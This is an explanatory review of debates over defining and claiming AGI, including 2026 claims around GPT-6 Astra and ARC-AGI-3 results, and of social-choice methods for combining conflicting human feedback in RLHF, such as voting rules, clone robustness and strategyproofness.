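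It also matters who sets the test. Morris and colleagues work for a company that builds some of the systems they rate. Altmeyer and colleagues criticise that company for calling AlphaGeometry, its geometry-solving program, a milestone towards AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) proposes that anyone judging a definition of AGI should also record who wrote it, who profits from it, who certifies the results and who may revise it. He argues that a developer's definition may still be good, but that the developer's interests make it less suitable as a public standard. The outside auditing that Altmeyer and colleagues recommend would deal with much of this problem without changing the definition.

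### Whether AGI should be the goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) went further in a position paper at the following year's ICML, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They argue that the field should give up AGI as its guiding goal, however carefully anyone defines it. They describe six "traps" that make it harder to choose good research goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

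One trap is the illusion of consensus, in which people assume they share a goal because they use the same term. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI by economically valuable work, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite reports that its agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Another trap is "supercharging bad science". If a concept is vague, researchers can interpret almost any result as progress towards it after the fact. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues draw here on Altmeyer and colleagues' criticism of Gurnee and Tegmark. A third trap, "generality debt", means relying on a system's supposed generality to put off deciding what it is for. Engineers then have trouble testing the system because nobody has specified the conditions in which it should work.

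Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend pursuing varied, specific goals and giving other disciplines and affected communities a larger role in choosing them. They consider the best objection to their argument, that better definitions could avoid the traps, and give Morris and colleagues as an example. They accept that such efforts may help, but reply that people usually want AGI as a single unifying goal, which conflicts with having many specific ones, and that the word now attracts hype however it is defined.

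This is a good argument against organising a field around AGI, but a weaker one against measuring it. A regulator may need to know how broadly capable a system is even if no researcher should aim for breadth. If the field does want one overall goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest supporting and benefiting human beings, but that goal is at least as vague as AGI and open to just as much disagreement.

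### The AGI claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI uses, posted "AGI has arrived", his second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot.

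Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agreed that Huang had given no definitions, but it also criticised Marcus, who had helped to develop the definition used by Hendrycks and colleagues yet answered Huang with a different standard, a list of ten tasks from a bet. Altmeyer and colleagues' demand for a test fixed in advance applies to both Huang and Marcus.

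A week after the launch, the AGI Society, a research association, assessed Astra against published tests in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper found that neither Huang nor Brockman had given a definition, test or threshold, and that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI. It listed strong results for Astra, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. It also warned against adding together the abilities of different systems. For example, a stronger internal OpenAI model produced the proof about the equations of fluid flow that the company announced that month, while Astra formalised and checked it.

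The most informative result is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, so players must work out both the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own visible notes, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps. With hidden reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Before launching the benchmark, ARC Prize had predicted that people would remain more efficient. This is close to the kind of test Altmeyer and colleagues asked for, since the prediction could have been wrong, and it was. ARC Prize had also said in advance that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

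These results make part of the 2024 argument out of date. Altmeyer and colleagues worried that apparent abilities might come from memorised training data, but a model cannot solve new games or prove an open theorem by recalling the answer. Nor does anyone need a probe to find a world model in Astra, because its notes recorded, in its own compact shorthand, where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. At the same effort setting, its score rose from 54.8% to 99.9% when the software preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long histories, which suggests that the model was using information beyond those notes. The case for AGI now depends on what models can do, and experiments on random networks and bond yields do not affect it.

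Philosophers and scientists had made that case before Astra appeared. In a *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that current systems were already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. As Johnson explains in an article for the University of California, they judge AI by increasingly demanding tiers of evidence, much as people judge each other. The first is adequate conversation, and the second includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. They consider both met. They do not require the third, revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, because few people reach it either.

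In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), later revised to respond to the commentary, Subasioglu and Subasioglu object that a series of tests can establish general intelligence only if each test measures what people think it measures. A high score may reflect the training data and not an ability to learn. Their example was an earlier version of the ARC games, on which systems scored in the low single digits. Astra's results make that example much less persuasive, but the general point still applies to exams whose questions may have been in the training data.

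Chen and colleagues' tiers also leave out the breadth that Morris and colleagues require for Competent AGI, which depends on performance across most cognitive tasks. An olympiad medal shows how good a system is at one thing. Astra's benchmark scores don't show whether it qualifies, because they measure the percentage of tasks it solved rather than its percentile among skilled adults. Genewein and colleagues think current models fall short of Competent AGI.

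Other definitions of AGI lead to different answers. Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that he still dates AGI to the first large language models. Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI for decades, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra cannot. One such failure would refute the claim that Astra matches every human ability, but not the claim that it is a Competent AGI, since Morris and colleagues allow for some gaps. Brockman and Huang did not say which claim they were making, so nobody can tell what evidence would prove them wrong.

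## Conitzer et al.: using social choice to combine conflicting feedback

Conitzer and colleagues ask how to steer AI systems when people disagree about what those systems should do. RLHF already combines people's preferences, but nobody chose the rule it uses to do so. Conitzer and colleagues argue that social choice theory can help developers decide whom to ask for feedback, what form it should take, and how to combine it. The paper draws on a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley on social choice for AI ethics and safety.

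Conitzer et al. expect a more principled method of combining feedback to produce fairer systems that more people accept. They also expect it to improve accuracy on factual questions, because a varied group is less likely to miss something important. They do not recommend any one voting rule.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Modern social choice theory began in 1951 with a theorem by Kenneth Arrow. Suppose voters rank three or more options, and a rule turns their rankings into one collective ranking. Arrow wanted the rule to work for any set of rankings and to put A above B whenever every voter does. He also wanted the collective order of A and B to depend only on how voters order those two. He proved that only a dictatorship meets all these conditions, meaning that the collective ranking puts A above B whenever one particular voter does, whatever the others prefer.

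The theorem means that every voting rule violates at least one of the conditions, but sensible voting is still possible. Most rules violate the last condition, known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. They do so in different ways, so they can choose different winners from the same ballots.

### One set of ballots, three winners

Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, which could be three answers to the same prompt.

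| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

- The Borda count gives an option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot. C wins with 25 points, B has 24 and A has 20.
- Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and passes its six ballots to the voters' next choices. A then beats B by 12 to 11.
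- Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the majorities form a cycle. The rule drops the narrowest result, A's win over B, which leaves B first, C second and A third.

All three rules count every voter equally, and the ballots alone cannot settle which result is right.

RLHF follows the Borda count under idealised conditions, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). The conditions are that people compare every pair of responses equally often, that there is plenty of data, and that the reward model can give each response any score. Fitting adjusts the rewards until each response's predicted average win rate matches the observed one, apart from a small correction that keeps the rewards from growing too large. Raising a response's reward raises its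 predicted win rate against every rival, so the responses with the highest observed win rates get the highest rewards. A response's average win rate is its Borda score divided by the number of comparisons it took part in.

In the example, C wins 25 of its 46 comparisons, B wins 24 and A wins 20. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these results gives C a reward of about 0.12, B 0.06 and A −0.17. It predicts that 51% of voters prefer C to B, although only 10 of the 23 (43%) do.

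Developers can also change the voting rule unintentionally. Many prominent projects keep only the majority's choice for each pair before fitting the reward model, according to a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. This turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. In the example, each option wins one contest, so all three tie.

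The Borda count is a defensible rule. It favours responses that most people find acceptable over ones that a narrow majority loves and everyone else dislikes, though critics say this rewards blandness. Its sensitivity to near-copies, or clones, is a more serious problem for chatbots, because language models often produce several versions of the same answer.

The 23-voter example illustrates this if we add a near-copy of B that every voter ranks just below B. The Borda scores become 47 for B, 35 for C, 32 for A and 24 for the copy, so the winner changes from C to B even though no voter has changed their ranking of A, B and C. If voters were indifferent between B and its copy, and the two split the points for that comparison, each would score 35.5 and still beat C. Instant runoff would still choose A, and ranked pairs would still choose B.

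### Where a vote could enter training

Conitzer and colleagues propose several points at which developers could add an explicit voting rule.

**Combining several people's rankings.** In ordinary RLHF, one person may be the only judge of a given set of responses. In this approach, several people rank the same set, a voting rule combines their rankings into one, and developers train the reward model on the combined ranking. This is the smallest change to existing practice, but each set of responses needs several judges.

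**Combining predicted ratings.** Developers train a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response. They then create a set of simulated people who match the affected population, predict each one's rating, and combine the ratings into a single reward. If young people supplied most of the feedback, developers could still weight older people in proportion to their share of the population. But the predictions may be poor for groups that gave little feedback, and the rule for combining ratings cannot correct them.

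**Simulating a vote on the response.** The predicted ratings can instead serve as ballots in an election between possible responses. Developers can train the model to produce the winners, or hold the election each time a user sends a prompt. The second option would avoid this stage of training, but the system would have to generate many responses and predict many ratings before replying. A voting rule that selects several winners could produce a list of typical answers to a controversial question.

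All three depend on who gives the feedback. Developers have often recruited people through crowdwork services such as Mechanical Turk. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing methods for selecting citizens' assemblies, or letting the people affected elect representatives. They also want feedback to be natural to give, informative and usable in training. Written comments are natural to give and informative, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a language model could convert them into ratings.

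People may also misreport their preferences to influence the result. Suppose three people honestly rate a response 3, 6 and 6 out of ten, and the system uses the mean, which is 5. If the first person reports 0 instead, the mean falls to 4, closer to their honest rating of 3. The median would be 6 in both cases. When the system uses the median, nobody can bring the result closer to their own rating by lying.

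Rankings offer no such easy solution, since every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards dishonesty. In the 23-voter example, two of the nine voters who rank B first and C second could pretend to like C least. B would then have 24 points, C 23 and A 22, so their favourite would win.

### What later theory found

Conitzer and colleagues proposed a research agenda but proved no new theorems. Other researchers have since proved many, and papers as recent as *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cite Conitzer et al. among those who argued for applying social choice to alignment.

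Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, dropped the assumption that a reward model can give each response any score and studied linear reward models, which calculate a reward as a weighted sum of a response's features. They proved that standard fitting can then violate unanimity by giving a response a higher reward than one that everyone prefers to it. This can happen because every comparison affects the same few weights, so fitting the rest of the data well may reverse a pair on which everyone agrees. The fitted model can also contradict a consistent set of majority preferences, even when another linear model would match them all.

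Ge and colleagues designed a rule based on Copeland's that avoids both failures. Their proof shows that the failures can occur, but not how often, and Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that perfect unanimity is unlikely in practice. Later work by Hollender and Kraiczy, described in the survey, extends the failure of unanimity beyond linear models. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) examines the trade-offs of imposing the two properties anyway.

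Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much satisfaction a training method can lose. They define distortion as

highest achievable average utility / average utility of the trained model

in the worst case, where each person's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1. The results depend on β, which measures how reliably people choose what they like better. At β = 5, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one over 99% of the time.

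Comparisons show which response people prefer but are a poor guide to how strongly they prefer it. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2, or roughly 2.5 at β = 5. When training can move the model any distance from its pretrained version, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about β for large β, twice that minimum. Developers normally limit this distance, and the worst-case distortion can then grow exponentially with β, or be unbounded if the pairs are sampled in certain ways.

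An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum in both settings. It trains a model to do as well as possible when its responses are compared head-to-head with those of any rival model. Without a limit on how far the model may move, this method gives a voting rule known as the maximal lottery, which can select a mixture of options. In the 23-voter example, the model would answer B 64% of the time, A 27% and C, the Borda winner, only 9%. Adding the near-copy of B would change nothing. But Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can affect a maximal lottery if voters do not treat them as exact duplicates.

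The survey also reports that, under some assumptions about people's preferences, two comparisons from each person provide enough information to optimise for any standard of collective welfare, while one comparison does not. This supports Conitzer and colleagues' view that the form of the feedback matters as well as the voting rule.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proved that standard reward fitting is sensitive to near-copies of responses and that a weighted version is not. The weighted version weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other response in the data, so a response and its near-copy share a weight instead of counting twice.

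Procaccia and colleagues tested the standard and weighted methods on descriptions of Paris that GPT-4o mini wrote. The same model also played annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard method, romance had the highest average reward at first, but art overtook it once near-copies were added. With the weighted method, the rewards hardly changed. The researchers caution that one staged example cannot show how common the problem is. The weighted method also requires someone to decide how to measure the similarity of two responses.

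In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues proved that a single strategic labeller can make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad under an existing method for combining diverse preferences. They also proved that any method that never rewards lying achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible welfare with k labellers, or 1% with 100 labellers. They proposed a compromise based on medians, which nearly removes the incentive to lie and approaches the best outcome as labellers and data increase. This appears to conflict with the 1/k limit, but it holds only under restrictive assumptions about which behaviours a model can learn.

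Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, found that ordinary RLHF gives labellers no reason to lie if they choose without random error. But their setting assumes that the finished model chooses between two options at a time, drawn in the same way as the labellers' options. On average, the model then behaves as if it picked a random labeller for each question and copied that person's choice. A chatbot trained to find the highest-reward response among many is closer to Siththaranjan and colleagues' setting, in which labellers can benefit from lying.

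### Experiments on preference data and trained models

There is less experimental evidence than theory. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. Their data mixed judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness without labelling which was which. The models detected where the two goals conflicted. Penalising responses with uncertain scores also made the models much less likely to favour answers produced by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

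Two later papers offer ways to train under a different voting rule. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, showed that Nash learning approximates the maximal lottery. In controlled experiments, it followed majority preferences and handled cycles and irrelevant options better than standard RLHF. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, designed training objectives that correspond to other rules, including Copeland's, so developers could change the voting rule by changing the objective.

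Who gives the feedback also makes a difference. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) drew a panel of 145 people from a public dataset of human feedback, using the selection method of citizens' assemblies. The panel approximately matched the US adult population on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion. The researchers trained some Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on the panel's choices, and others on the choices of everyone in the dataset. They compared the models' behaviour with a 75-clause constitution that a representative US panel helped produce in an earlier project.

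The models trained on the selected panel's feedback ranked first under all six methods that Sana and colleagues used to combine the evaluation results. Training on everyone's feedback, but giving more weight to people the selection method was more likely to pick, also beat unweighted training. The advantage grew with model size. These results are good evidence for Conitzer and colleagues' claim that it matters whom developers ask. They don't test the proposals for combining the answers, because Sana and colleagues used the voting rules only to rank the finished models.

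Wojtowicz and colleagues compared rules for combining preferences, using data from 2,387 people who had judged language-model responses. They calculated the outcomes from fitted preferences and did not train a new chatbot. Some people did worse than if the model had chosen at random, whether the rule was RLHF, maximising average welfare or copying randomly chosen individuals. Setting a minimum level of welfare for each person prevented this but lowered the average, mainly because a small number of people had preferences that were hard to satisfy without making others worse off. In theory, copying random individuals can lead to extreme losses, but these did not occur in this dataset or in three others, on kidney allocation, food donation and trolley problems.

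### Whether to combine preferences at all

Taylor Sorensen and colleagues argue for a different goal in another ICML 2024 position paper, *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. They describe three ways for AI to reflect disagreement instead of resolving it. A model could present the range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular perspective on request, or give different answers in the proportions found in a population.

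Conitzer and colleagues discuss rules that choose several answers or give each a probability, and they consider building separate systems for groups that disagree. They compare this to a dinner party that splits up and goes to two restaurants. Separate systems work well for matters of taste, such as how formal a chatbot should be, but less well when one user's answer affects other people. For example, if people disagree about whether a model should help with a dangerous chemistry question and each user gets the model they prefer, anyone who holds the most permissive view will get a model that follows it.

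Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a more basic objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025). They argue that preferences are the wrong thing to combine, because people's choices do not fully express their values and some values have no common scale on which to trade them off. They would instead align an AI system with standards that suit its social role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. A medical assistant, for instance, would follow standards for good medical advice rather than give the answers patients liked best.

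This objection is strong against treating every choice between two outputs as a vote on values, but weaker against social choice as a whole, which also studies how to combine judgments about whether statements are true or principles are acceptable. Conitzer and colleagues also consider treating ethical principles as the voters, each ranking the possible responses. Negotiators may also fail to agree, and they then need a procedure for deciding.

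### Who chooses the voters and the rule

In the 23-voter example, anyone who knows the ballots and can choose the rule can choose the winner. Voting on the rule doesn't solve this, because that vote needs a rule too. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their methods give power to whoever sets the weights and the minimum levels of welfare, and they leave open who that should be. They reply that developers using ordinary RLHF already set weights when they choose labellers, only less visibly. That is a good argument for stating the rule openly, and developers could go further by committing to a rule before they see the feedback, though neither step gives the public a say in the choice.

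So far, public input has been used more to write principles than to choose voting rules. The constitution that Sana and colleagues used came from *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). In that project, Saffron Huang and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, trained a language model on principles drawn from public input. Conitzer and colleagues cite it as an example of the more principled approach they want. But a public constitution still leaves decisions to the developer. Halpern and colleagues point out that principles can conflict, and that someone must use discretion to decide which prevails in a particular case.
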